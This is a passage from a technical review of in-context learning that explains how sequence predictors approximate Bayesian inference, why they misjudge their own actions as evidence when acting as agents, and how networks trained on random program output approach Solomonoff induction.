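Large language models can also play bandits in context, with the rules and past results in the prompt, though their original training on text doesn't reward good exploration. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with many prompts. The only configuration that explored satisfactorily was GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning and a summary of each arm's results in place of the full history. The summary supplied the sufficient statistics, so the model didn't have to work out the counts itself. In most failures, the model abandoned the best arm early and never returned to it.

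Further training improves language models' exploration. In *EVOLvE* (2024), Nie, Su and colleagues fine-tuned language models on the choices of an optimal exploration algorithm, and small models trained this way explored better than larger ones without the training. This fits Duan and colleagues' earlier finding that a network can imitate a good explorer more easily than it can discover the same behaviour from reward. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues found that models often settled on an arm too early and sometimes described the right strategy but didn't follow it. Fine-tuning on reward increased exploration and narrowed the gap between the models' reasoning and their actions. All three studies used models that are now several generations old, so we can't infer from them how well the newest models explore.

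Researchers have also studied in-context reinforcement learning by training transformers from the start on records of other agents learning. In their 2026 review, Genewein and colleagues describe Algorithm Distillation, in which Laskin and colleagues trained a transformer on histories of a reinforcement learning algorithm improving over many episodes. The transformer learned to improve from episode to episode with its weights fixed. It can learn to explore even when exploration lowers reward, because the training histories already contain exploration. But the best predictor of those histories would explore as the original algorithm did, including any wasted steps, so low log-loss on them doesn't guarantee Bayes-optimal exploration.

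## Why is a good predictor not yet a good agent?

The simplest way to turn a sequence predictor into an agent is to train it on recordings of someone doing a task and then let it take the actions it predicts. This can fail even if the network predicts the recordings perfectly. If the person in the recordings knew something that the recordings leave out, the network will wrongly treat its own actions as evidence of what that person knew.

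### Two doors

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) explains the problem with a guessing game, adapted here. A prize is behind the left or the right door with equal probability. An expert knows where the prize is and opens that door. Recordings of the expert's games show which door the expert opened and what was behind it, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

Half of the recordings are therefore "left, prize" and half are "right, prize". A network with the lowest possible log-loss gives each door a probability of 1/2 and, once a door is open, predicts a prize with certainty. Both predictions are correct when the expert chooses the door.

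Now the network acts. It samples a door, say the left one, and this choice becomes part of its input. The input looks just like a recording in which the expert opened the left door, so the network's next prediction implies this update:

P(prize left | opens left) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1.

The 1 is the probability that the expert opens the left door when the prize is on the left, and the 0 is the probability that it does so when the prize is on the right. The network now predicts a prize with certainty but will find one only half the time. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

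The update uses the wrong probabilities. The network chose without knowing where the prize was, so it had a probability of 1/2 of opening the left door in either case. The correct update is

P(prize left | do(opens left)) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½.

The notation do(…), from causal inference, marks the action as an intervention, meaning that the agent set it without access to the hidden facts. An intervention can change what happens next, but it is not evidence about where the prize already was; that evidence comes only from what is behind the open door.

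The same correction applies to longer histories. Let E(aₜ | τ, past) be the probability that the expert takes action aₜ in task τ, and let oₜ be the observation that follows. Up to rescaling, the two posteriors are

- w(τ) × the product over t of E(aₜ | τ, past) τ(oₜ | past, aₜ), if an expert chose the actions;
- w(τ) × the product over t of τ(oₜ | past, aₜ), if the agent chose them.

The second formula is the belief update that a Bayes-optimal agent uses when it plans over beliefs. It leaves out the action probabilities because a policy with no hidden information about the task gives an action the same probability in every task, so these factors cancel (Suwandi, 2026, *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*).

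### A delusion that feeds itself

In the two-door example, the mistake becomes clear as soon as the door opens, but it can last much longer when rewards are noisy. Ortega and colleagues' second example is a five-armed bandit in which the best arm gives a reward 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best but pulls it only 60% of the time, and pulls each of the others 10%.

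An expert's pull is therefore six times as likely if the arm is the best one. This is how a single pull should change the odds that the pulled arm, rather than any particular other arm, is the best:

| Result of the pull | If the agent chose the arm | If the expert chose the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | multiply by 3 | multiply by 18 |
| No reward | divide by 3 | multiply by 2 |

An agent that treats its own pulls as the expert's becomes more confident that an arm is the best each time it pulls that arm, even when it gets no reward. After one unrewarded pull, it raises the probability that this arm is the best from 1/5 to 1/3, when the probability should fall to 1/13.

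Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of 20 pulls for each kind of update. When the agent treated its actions as evidence, it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs, pulling it 19 times in one of them. When it treated them as interventions, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three runs. Three runs only illustrate the pattern, but the odds in the table explain it.

### Why more recordings don't help

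*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) points out that a larger network or more recordings of the same kind won't fix this, because the network isn't making a prediction error. In the two-door game, the recordings would look the same if both doors always hid a prize and the expert chose at random. No learning method can use the recordings alone to distinguish that game from the real one.

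Letting the network act inside a recording doesn't work either. If the network opens the right-hand door where the expert opened the left, the recording doesn't show what was behind the right-hand door, and another recording that starts with that door may come from a different task. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues described learning to act from such recordings as an open problem that requires extra assumptions about what the expert knew.

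Self-delusion doesn't arise if the recordings contain everything that guided the expert's choices, and it matters little if the observations soon reveal the task. Text is a harder case because writers usually know things they don't write down. Douglas and colleagues imagine a language model that guesses that a research paper's author is "Maxwell". In its training data, a name in that position usually came from someone who knew the answer, so the model treats its own guess as good evidence and bases its later text on it.

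### Training on the agent's own actions

Ortega and colleagues propose counterfactual teaching, in which the network acts in a simulated task and an expert who knows the task gives the action they would have taken at each step. The loss scores the network's prediction of the expert's action, but only the network's own action enters the history. In the two-door game, training now includes histories such as "left, nothing", with "right" as the expert's answer.

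The network chose the actions in these histories without access to hidden information, so the best predictor uses the second posterior. Sampling from its predictions is then Thompson sampling. The drawback is that an expert must be available throughout training.

Masking the actions in the loss is not enough, because a network trained only to predict what is behind the door still learns from the expert's recordings that every choice leads to a prize. Hiding the actions from the network's input would prevent this false inference, but a bandit player has to know which arm produced each reward. The factor E has to be removed from the posterior, but an ordinary network has no separate component that computes it.

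An agent with an explicit mixture can avoid treating its own actions as evidence. Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, does this for a Solomonoff-style mixture over programs that generate both actions and observations. The agent updates its beliefs only on the world's responses, and acts by sampling a program from the posterior. It aims to take the action the world would have produced in its place. Ortega proves that the total divergence from this target is finite in a setting where the agent sometimes sees such actions and sometimes has to supply them. Genewein and colleagues note that this proposal has not yet been tested empirically.

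Douglas and colleagues recommend retraining the network on its own behaviour. In the two-door game, half of the new recordings end without a prize, so the predicted chance of a prize falls to 1/2. This works only because the recordings include the environment's response. Ortega and colleagues warn that simply adding a language model's output to the next training corpus will reinforce the model's delusions.

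When the agent acts on its own, it also takes actions that the expert never took. Suwandi explains that the training loss does not constrain predictions for actions that never occurred in training. An agent that searches for the highest predicted reward tends to choose actions whose rewards the network overestimates.

### Asking a predictor for success

Some networks are trained on a mixture of good and bad play. To get good play from such a network, the user conditions it on a successful outcome and samples the next action. Douglas and colleagues show that this can fail even when there is no hidden information.

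One example is a game with three rounds, where the player chooses a diamond or a heart in each round. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. If players choose at random, 1/8 of all games are wins that start with a diamond, and 1/4 are wins that start with a heart. Only a third of winning games therefore start with a diamond, so a network that plays by predicting the moves in winning games chooses a diamond, the best first card, with probability 1/3.

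After playing a diamond, the network would always win, because every winning game that starts with a diamond continues with two more diamonds. But it chooses the first card as if a random player would finish the game. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence.

Retraining helps here too. The network wins 2/3 of its own games, and half of those wins start with a diamond. If it trains on its own games and is again conditioned on winning, it plays a diamond first with probability 1/2. Further rounds raise this probability to 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to an optimal policy, and in their experiments on simple games, retraining reduced both kinds of failure.

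This procedure is a form of reinforcement learning, since each round makes the actions that led to success more probable. The proof covers a single environment whose state the agent can see. If that state includes the agent's belief about the task, the optimal policy is Bayes-optimal exploration. Training on total reward with methods such as RL² has the same target, but it can fail to reach it, as it did in the RL² runs that only ever pulled the safe arm.

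### Decision-Pretrained Transformers

*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie et al., 2023) keeps the expert's knowledge out of the history. For each training task, a program generates a dataset of interactions, for example by acting at random. The network receives the dataset and a state, and learns to predict the optimal action in that state. Lee and colleagues call the trained network a Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT). In a new task, the DPT starts with an empty dataset, samples an action from its predictions, adds the result to the dataset and repeats.

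The method relies on compliance, the condition that every action in the dataset depends only on what the dataset already contains. Random choices and ordinary learning algorithms satisfy this condition, but an expert who knows the task doesn't. Lee and colleagues prove that, under compliance, a perfectly trained DPT behaves exactly like posterior sampling.

The proof needs a modification for tasks with many steps. Posterior sampling draws one task per episode and keeps it, whereas a network that samples each action separately could switch between guesses about the task. Lee and colleagues therefore also give the network the states and actions from earlier in the episode. In training those actions come from an expert, so the network later treats its own recent actions as an expert's. This would normally be self-delusion, but here it is useful because it commits the network to one guess until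 the episode ends. The experiments did not include this addition.

On five-armed bandits, DPT explored about as well as UCB and Thompson sampling, although its training never rewarded exploration. In another experiment, the arms shared a hidden structure, so pulling one arm gave information about the others. The training datasets came from a Thompson sampler that ignored this structure, but DPT learned to exploit it and clearly outperformed the sampler.

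Lee and colleagues also trained a version on datasets that included an expert's choices, which violates compliance. On such datasets, it behaved like a cautious algorithm that avoids rarely tried arms. That is sensible when an expert chose many of the actions, but it would be a delusion if the network had collected the data itself.

Even a perfect DPT falls short of Bayes-optimal exploration, because it only takes actions that are optimal in at least one task. In Wang and colleagues' bandit with an informative arm, an expert who already knows the best arm never pulls the informative one. A perfect DPT would never pull it either, so it would have to search the other arms one by one.

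In practice, an easier training problem may matter more than a better target. Lee and colleagues tested DPT and RL² in a dark ten-by-ten room with a hidden goal, and DPT reached a higher final reward. The comparison isn't quite even, because RL² had only four episodes to adapt and DPT had up to 40. DPT also needs an optimal action for every training example, though it performed nearly as well when trained on another trained agent's actions instead.

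### Algorithm Distillation

*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin et al., 2022) introduces Algorithm Distillation, which trains a transformer on the histories of a learning algorithm. Because the algorithm improves as it learns, the transformer must produce a better policy than the one in its context to predict accurately.

*Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) describes a framework in which one algorithm collects the data in the context and another supplies the actions to predict. In DPT, the second algorithm is an expert that is given the task. In Algorithm Distillation, a single learning algorithm does both jobs. It isn't given the task, so its actions carry no hidden information as long as the context contains everything it has learned from. If the context holds only an excerpt of the history, the actions may reflect earlier experience outside the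 excerpt, which brings back some risk of self-delusion.

A perfect imitator would explore as the original algorithm does, but Laskin and colleagues found that their transformer needed less data to learn than the original did. Lee and colleagues found that DPT made better use of randomly collected data in the dark room than Algorithm Distillation did. They attribute this to the training targets, since Algorithm Distillation's target is a better policy than the one in the data, while DPT's is the optimal policy. DPT also did better when both methods were trained on data from the same learning algorithm.

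### Language models as agents

In their 2026 review, Genewein and colleagues argue that pretraining on text teaches a network the belief updates of a passive observer. To learn the updates an agent needs, the network has to interact with something and see the results. They regard reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on ratings of its own answers, as a practical correction, but say a principled method that works at scale is still missing. Douglas and colleagues suggest that this kind of training improves language models partly by reducing self-delusion. If so, the two-door argument applies most directly to models trained only on text prediction.

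The review also cites evidence that language models act worse than their knowledge allows. In LMAct, a benchmark with up to a million tokens of expert demonstrations, leading models could explain how to play tic-tac-toe perfectly but often played it badly. Extra demonstrations frequently made no difference or lowered performance. In BALROG, a set of six game environments, the best models made only modest progress, and adding images often made them perform worse. Genewein and colleagues conclude that interactive performance was still brittle in early 2026, but the models in these benchmarks are now several generations old.

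These failures are weak evidence of self-delusion. A tic-tac-toe board shows everything an expert needs to choose a move, so there is no hidden fact for the model to misjudge. *LMAct* calls the problem a knowing–doing gap and doesn't attribute it to delusions specifically. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studies a similar gap in a grid world by editing a model's reasoning text or internal activations and checking whether its actions change.

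A direct test of self-delusion would present the same guess to a model in two ways, once as the model's own earlier output and once as the answer of someone who had checked. The model should become more confident only in the second case.

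## When does training produce something other than the Bayesian answer?

Self-delusion can mislead even a network that predicts its training data perfectly. Separately, a trained network may not reach the lowest possible training loss. This often helps, because the predictor with the lowest loss on a finite dataset has memorised the data. A network that predicts new sequences well must therefore have a higher training loss than that predictor.

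### Memorisation as the optimum

The proof that training favours ξ assumes unlimited data. Suppose instead that the training set is a fixed collection of N sequences, and let p̂(x) be the fraction of them that equal x. The average training loss is then

(1/N) Σ −log₂ π(xᵢ) = H(p̂) + D(p̂ ‖ π).

This is the earlier decomposition with p̂ in place of ξ. By Gibbs' inequality, the only minimizer is π = p̂, which assigns each training sequence its observed frequency and every other sequence probability zero.

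For example, a training set might contain 1,000 sequences of 20 tosses from the mint that makes coins of every bias. The mixture ξ has an expected loss of 16.1 bits per sequence. The memorising predictor p̂ has an average loss of at most 10 bits on the training set, because it spreads its probability over at most 1,000 sequences. But about four in five new sequences from the mint are not in the training set, and p̂ has infinite loss on each of them.

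A network flexible enough to represent p̂ and trained to convergence would therefore memorise its training set. If a network generalises, Bayes' rule alone can't explain why, because something other than the training loss must have stopped it from learning p̂. The network may have too few weights, training may have stopped early or penalised large weights, or gradient descent may find simple functions first.

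A simulator that generates fresh sequences at every step prevents the network from memorising sequences, but the tasks themselves may still come from a fixed list. The best predictor depends on which parts of the data are new each time:

| Training data | Predictor with the lowest training loss |
|---|---|
| A fixed set of sequences | Memorised frequencies, p̂ |
| Fresh sequences from a fixed list of tasks | Bayesian mixture over the list |
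| Fresh sequences from fresh tasks | Bayesian mixture over the whole family of tasks |

Kirsch (2025), in *Automating AI Research*, reports that transformers roughly followed these rows, moving from memorisation to identifying the task, and then to a general ability to learn new tasks from examples. He names memory capacity as one of the crucial factors.

### Two Bayesian answers to one regression problem

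*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of training on a fixed list of tasks. Each task τ is a vector of eight numbers drawn from a standard Gaussian. An input x is also eight random numbers, and its target is y = τ·x plus Gaussian noise with variance σ² = 0.25. A transformer receives up to 16 inputs one at a time and predicts each target from the current input and the earlier input-target pairs.

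Raventós and colleagues drew M tasks before training and trained only on those, with fresh inputs and noise in every sequence. The loss was squared error, so the best prediction is a posterior mean, which can be computed under either of two natural priors.

If the prior is the list of training tasks τ₁, …, τ_M, each equally likely, the estimate of the task is

τ̂ = Σ pᵢ τᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp[−Σⱼ (yⱼ − τᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²].

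The list predictor weights each listed task by how well it fits the examples so far, and it has the lowest possible training loss.

If the prior is the full Gaussian family, the estimate is

τ̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where the rows of X are the inputs so far, y contains their targets, and I is the identity matrix. This is ridge regression, a standard method that fits a line to the data while pulling the estimate towards zero. It doesn't use the list and is optimal for new tasks from the family.

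For example, suppose each task is a single slope and the list contains only −1 and 1. If the true slope is 1 and the first example is x = 1, y = 1, the list predictor estimates 0.999 and ridge regression estimates 0.80. Now suppose the true slope is 0.5, which isn't on the list, and four examples all have x = 1 and y = 0.5. Ridge regression estimates 0.47, but the list predictor estimates 1.00, and more examples would increase the probability it assigns to that wrong slope.

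### The task-diversity threshold

With up to about 64 training tasks, Raventós and colleagues' main network closely matched the list predictor, doing very well on the training tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, the network's errors moved gradually towards those of ridge regression.

To test whether this was a real change of solution, the researchers kept the list fixed and trained on more sequences per task. More data should bring the network closer to the list predictor, because the list predictor minimizes the training loss. This happened only when the number of tasks on the list was below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ (16,384 and 32,768). With longer lists, more data brought the network closer to ridge regression. For a smaller network, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

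Above the threshold, the network does not give the Bayesian answer for its actual training set. The list predictor would have a lower training loss. At 32,768 tasks, the network had seen each task in about 3,900 sequences, so it had plenty of data about the list. On new tasks, however, the network did about as well as ridge regression and much better than the list predictor.

This isn't simply because a long list resembles the whole family, since at the threshold the list predictor was still clearly worse than ridge regression on new tasks. Blurred memory of the list doesn't seem to explain it either. Raventós and colleagues replaced each listed task with a small Gaussian cloud, sized to work best on new tasks, and the network still outperformed the resulting predictor.

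The threshold also grew slowly with the problem's dimension, from roughly 2¹⁴ tasks at 8 dimensions to 2¹⁵ at 16 and 2¹⁶ at 32, although the number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially with dimension. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but made performance worse. Making the small network wider or deeper raised the threshold.

Generalising to new tasks can reduce accuracy on the training tasks, by an amount that depends on the learner. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares two kinds of learner on between 24 and 192 training tasks, with the total number of training prompts fixed. For both, training on more tasks narrowed the performance gap between training tasks and new ones. The kernel learner, which uses fixed features, became less accurate on its training tasks, while the learner that could adapt its features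 mainly improved on new tasks.

### Solutions that appear and then fade

A network trained on an intermediate number of tasks can learn the general solution and later lose it. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) calls this the transient ridge phenomenon. Its transformers behaved like ridge regression early in training and then specialised in the training tasks. Stopping training between these two stages would therefore give a better predictor for new tasks than finishing it.

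Raventós and colleagues had seen the same pattern below their threshold. For most lists of up to 1,024 tasks, quadrupling the number of tasks roughly doubled how long the small network trained before it came closest to ridge regression. With longer lists, the network kept getting closer throughout two million training steps. They took this break in the trend as evidence that the networks were not merely undertrained, though they acknowledged that training was finite and that the learning rate fell over time.

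Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, dispute this. In their regression experiments with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks approached both predictors during training, but approached the list predictor faster. Wurgaft and colleagues expect such networks to turn away from ridge regression eventually, perhaps after very long training. Their networks did not do so within 100,000 steps, and their lists were much shorter than those at Raventós and colleagues' thresholds. The experiment shows that getting closer to ridge regression doesn't rule out later specialisation, but it doesn't show that specialisation always follows.

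The final solution may also combine both strategies. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) studies a task that a network could solve from its weights or from its context. It reports that long training led to a hybrid, in which the network used knowledge stored in its weights but the context constrained how it used that knowledge. The two strategies competed, but they also helped each other develop.

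### A tradeoff between loss and complexity

Why would a network learn a solution with a higher training loss at all? Wurgaft and colleagues' explanation is that training initially favours simple solutions and accepts more complex ones as evidence for them accumulates. They describe the network's prediction as a weighted average of the list predictor, with weight p, and the Bayesian predictor for the whole family, with weight 1 − p. The weight follows

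log [p / (1 − p)] = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔC.

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the list predictor's training loss is. ΔC is the list predictor's extra complexity, estimated by compressing the code and data each predictor needs. The constants α and γ, and an exponent β inside ΔC, come from fitting the formula to the trained networks.

Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. As N grows, the loss term can overtake it. The two terms are equal at

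N* = [ΔC / (γΔL)]^(1/(1−α)).

A longer list is more complex, and its predictions are closer to those of the whole family, so ΔC rises while ΔL falls. If α were 1/2, doubling ΔC and halving ΔL would make the switch happen 16 times later. The general solution could then last for any realistic amount of training.

Across many regression experiments with different networks and problems, the formula accounted for an average of 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions. It also fit urn and classification tasks well. Wider networks had a smaller complexity penalty and memorised more, which is consistent with Raventós and colleagues' finding that larger versions of their small network needed more tasks before they generalised.

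The complexity term is the weakest part of this explanation. A file compressor measures the length of a program, which may have little to do with how hard the program is for a transformer to learn. In three of the classification conditions, the researchers had to multiply the general predictor's code size by five to get a good fit. Carroll and colleagues reach a similar explanation by measuring complexity in the trained network itself. They use the local learning coefficient, which estimates how many effective parameters a solution uses.

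### How much data specialisation needs

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derive the order of the two solutions without fitting any constants. In their model there are M topics, each a fixed set of probabilities over K symbols. Every document comes from one topic, with each symbol drawn independently. The general rule for predicting the next symbol is

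(times seen so far + 1) / (symbols so far + K),

which for K = 2 is the rule for the coin of unknown bias. The specialised rule is the list predictor for the M topics.

To specialise, a learner has to estimate M(K − 1) probabilities. With n training symbols in total, even the best possible learner loses on average about M(K − 1)/(2n) nats per symbol more than the list predictor. The general rule belongs to a family with only K² parameters, regardless of the number of topics. A learner can benefit from it after about K²/(2G) symbols, where G is the average gain per symbol over uniform guessing.

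With 32 symbols, 512 topics and documents of 128 symbols, these formulas give roughly 2,000 training symbols as the amount needed to learn the general rule and about 16,000 for the specialised rule. Small transformers followed both scales closely. Their loss on new topics fell, then rose again once the number of training symbols passed MK. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that the specialised solution must eventually replace the general one as the dataset grows, unless something limits the network's parameters or training. They also object to calling the specialised solution memorisation, because it stores the topics rather than the training documents.

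Their theory covers the amount of data but not the course of training. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) studied that course in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, using two-layer transformers trained on a fixed list of Markov chains, in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. The general solution finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and predicts from what followed them. The specialised solution compresses the sequence into an internal vector that identifies the chain.

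Gibson and colleagues found that this vector represents the posterior over the listed chains. When they replaced it with the vector from a sequence produced by another chain, the network predicted according to that chain. Replacing the vector gives stronger evidence than a probe alone that the network uses the belief it represents.

The networks started to learn the general solution at around 94 chains. At this threshold, the researchers trained 64 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Some learned the general solution early, while others had not learned it after 50,000 steps. Slowing the development of the general circuit roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorisation by giving the network the chain's identity raised it about tenfold. The outcome therefore depends partly on which solution forms first, not only on the final loss and complexity of each.

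Gibson and colleagues also propose a second, higher threshold, above which the network could never store the list well enough to specialise. Below it, the general solution lasted longer as the number of chains increased, and the trend suggests that at some finite number it would last forever. They can't confirm this directly because the loss was still falling slowly when training ended. Such a limit would be consistent with Cagnetta and Christensen's conclusion, which makes an exception for networks with limited capacity.

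### The prior a trained network really has

These results complicate the idea that the task distribution serves as the network's prior. A new regression task has zero probability under a finite training list, so a network with that list as its prior could never identify it. Raventós and colleagues tested this on new tasks partway between pairs of training tasks. A network trained on 32 tasks failed on these tasks, as the list predictor did. A network trained on 32,768 tasks did as well as ridge regression, as if its prior covered the whole Gaussian family.

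When the researchers drew the training tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, networks trained on enough tasks approached the Bayesian predictor for that distribution. The networks had therefore learned the shape of the distribution from a finite sample of tasks rather than defaulting to ridge regression.

We therefore can't infer the effective prior from the training data alone. It also depends on the size of the network, the weight decay and the length of training. Near a threshold, it even depends on the random starting weights.

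Raventós and colleagues call the general solution non-Bayesian because it isn't optimal for the training list. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that it is Bayesian for the whole family, and that preferring it can be rational for a learner biased towards simplicity. Both descriptions are correct because they refer to different priors. If we choose the prior only after seeing what the network does, calling the network Bayesian does little to help us predict what it will do next.

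A network partway between the two solutions may not have a consistent prior at all. Suppose it averages the predictions for a coin known to land heads 90% of the time with those for a coin of unknown bias. It gives heads-then-tails a probability of 0.70 × 0.217 = 0.152, and tails-then-heads 0.30 × 0.617 = 0.185. A Bayesian predictor for coins with fixed biases gives both orders the same probability, whatever its prior. If it started with equal belief in the two possibilities, it would change their weights after every toss, whereas in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, training sets the weights and they stay the same throughout a sequence.

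## Can data from random programs teach a network Solomonoff induction?

The regression problems in Raventós and colleagues' experiments form a tiny family compared with all the sources a computer can simulate. Solomonoff induction is Bayesian prediction with a prior over that larger family. No algorithm can calculate its predictions exactly, but a computer supplied with random bits can draw approximate samples from its prior. In 2024, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained neural networks on such samples.

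### Kolmogorov complexity and the universal prior

A universal machine is a computer that can run any program, including programs that simulate other computers. Let U be a universal machine that reads its program one bit at a time from left to right and writes its output in the same direction without erasing any symbols.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A million tosses of a fair coin almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. No algorithm can compute K(x) for every string. To be sure that no shorter program prints x, we would have to run all the shorter programs, and we can't always tell whether a program that is still running will ever stop.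 Switching to another universal machine changes K(x) by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x.

Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, from 1964, gives every string the probability

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over the programs p that make U print x, possibly followed by more symbols. Each program counts only up to the bit at which x is complete, and ℓ(p) is its length. Since 2^(−ℓ(p)) is the chance that ℓ(p) fair coin tosses spell out p, M(x) is the chance that a universal machine with random input prints x first. The shortest program for x contributes 2^(−K(x)) on its own, so M(x) is at least that large.

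Solomonoff induction assigns the next symbol a the probability M(xa) / M(x). Suppose only two programs still fit the data. One is 10 bits long and prints 0 next, and the other is 14 bits long and prints 1. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/16,384, a ratio of 16 to 1, so the predicted probability of 0 is 16/17, or about 0.94. If the next symbol is 1, the shorter program is ruled out and the longer one gets all the weight.

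The prior covers random sources too, because a program can begin with a description of a source, such as a coin that lands heads three times in four, and use the rest of its random input to simulate the tosses. If the shortest description of a source μ has K(μ) bits, its prior weight is about 2^(−K(μ)). The general limit on a mixture's regret, log₂ [1 / w(τ)], then comes to about K(μ) bits. Solomonoff's convergence theorem limits the errors in the predicted probabilities in a similar way:

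Σₜ E Σₐ [M(a | past) − μ(a | past)]² ≤ K(μ) ln 2.

The first sum runs over every step of an endless sequence, and E is the average over pasts that μ produces. For a source with a complexity of 1,000 bits, the right side is 693. With two possible symbols, a prediction that is off by 0.1 adds 0.02 to the left side. The expected number of predictions that are off by 0.1 or more is therefore at most about 35,000 over the whole sequence. The theorem doesn't limit how late these errors can occur.

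For a source that always prints the same binary sequence, a simpler argument limits the number of wrong guesses. Each time the more probable symbol is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight disappears. If the shortest program for the sequence has N bits, it keeps its weight of 2^(−N) throughout, so the predictor can guess wrong at most N times.

### From samples to a training target

Grau-Moya and colleagues generate each training sequence by feeding random bits to a universal machine and recording its output. Each program p is a task τ with probability 2^(−ℓ(p)), and the Bayesian mixture ξ over these tasks is M. By the same proof as for coins, a network with the lowest possible log-loss on this data would predict as Solomonoff induction does. Exact inference is impossible here even in principle, whereas with TabPFN's prior it is too complicated in practice.

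Sampling exactly from M is also impossible, since programs can be arbitrarily long, run forever or print without end. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore cap the program length at L bits, the running time at s steps and the output at n symbols. The capped prior, M_{s,L,n}, counts only programs that print x within these limits. It never exceeds M and approaches it as all three limits grow. With any fixed limits, however, the ideal network would match the capped prior, not M. No general method can calculate the gap between the two, because such a method would make M computable.

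Another adjustment deals with programs that print x and then nothing more. Because of them, M's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. Suppose the programs that print x have a total weight of 12 units, of which 8 units go on to print 0, 2 print 1, and 2 print nothing more. Under M, the next symbol is then 0 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/6. The normalised prior leaves out the programs that print nothing more, so these probabilities become 4/5 and 1/5.

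A network's output probabilities always add up to 1, so the researchers trained towards the normalised prior. When a program's output was too short, they padded it with arbitrary symbols but computed the loss only on the real output. The padding therefore has no effect on the weights, and the network never has to predict whether a program will stop producing output.

### Sampling some programs more often than others

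Most random programs print something dull, such as the same symbol over and over. In the language that Grau-Moya and colleagues used, uniform sampling produced an interesting sequence only about once in 5,000 programs. The obvious remedy is to sample promising programs more often, but that changes the prior. They proved that the new prior is still universal if the sampling distribution Q meets three conditions:

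- Q is a computable probability measure. In particular, the probabilities of the possible continuations of any program add up to the probability of the program so far.
- Every finite program has a positive probability.
- The probability of any particular program approaches zero as it gets longer.

Under these conditions, sampling from Q and running the programs on U gives exactly the ordinary universal prior of a different universal machine, V. The proof uses arithmetic coding, which can turn a sample from Q into fair coin tosses and back. V reads coin tosses, decodes them into a program with the distribution Q, and runs that program on U. The last two conditions ensure that the program never runs out of randomness, so the conversion works in both directions. The rest of the proof shows that V can simulate every other machine.

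The first condition matters too. If Q gives each program of length ℓ a weight of 4^(−ℓ), half of the weight is lost with every extra bit. On a sequence of fair coin tosses, the predictions of the ordinary M approach 1/2, but with this Q, the probability of the symbol that comes next falls below 1/3 infinitely often.

In their 2026 review, Genewein and colleagues call this theorem profoundly important, because designers can favour human-like data without giving up convergence. But universality is a weak requirement when sequences are short. If Q makes a program a thousand times less likely than fair coin tosses would, the upper bound on regret for that program's output rises by about 10 bits. A badly chosen Q could add thousands of bits to the bound for the sources that matter and still satisfy the theorem.

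Grau-Moya and colleagues built such a sampler by fitting a simple model, in which each instruction depends on the previous two, to programs that had printed interesting sequences. This raised the share of interesting sequences from about 0.02% to 2.5%, which they report as a 137-fold improvement. The sampler's programs print more often and rarely contain pairs of instructions that cancel each other out. The researchers had not yet retrained their networks on its output when they released the paper in January 2024, so the paper's results come from the earlier sampling method.

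### Networks trained on program output

The programs are written in BrainPhoque, a variant of the minimalist language Brainf*ck. A BrainPhoque program works on a tape of cells that each hold a number from 0 to 16. Its seven instructions move left or right along the tape, add or subtract one, open or close a loop, and print the current cell. For example, a program that begins +[.+] first prints the numbers from 1 to 16 in order. It adds one to an empty cell, then repeatedly prints the cell and adds one until the value passes 16 and returns to 0. If all seven instructions are equally likely, one program in 16,807 begins this way.

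The generator picked each instruction only when execution first reached it and skipped unmatched closing brackets, so every program was valid. Each program had 200 tape cells, ran for 1,000 steps and printed at most 256 symbols. The experiment used the same five network designs in three sizes as the one with variable-order Markov sources, and each network again trained for 500,000 updates on batches of 128 sequences.

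Larger networks had lower losses, and losses were higher on sequences from longer programs. We would expect this from an approximation to Solomonoff induction, but most reasonable predictors would also do worse on such sequences.

Nobody can calculate M's loss on these sequences, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared the networks with an upper bound on it. M gives a sequence at least the weight of any one program that prints it, and because the language has seven instructions, each instruction in a program adds log₂ 7, or 2.81, bits to the bound. They took the program that had produced each sequence, removed redundant instructions (often a third of the total) and counted 2.81 bits for each one left. The five instructions in the counting example would add up to 14 bits. All the networks had a lower average loss than this bound, even though they had no access to the programs used to calculate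 it.

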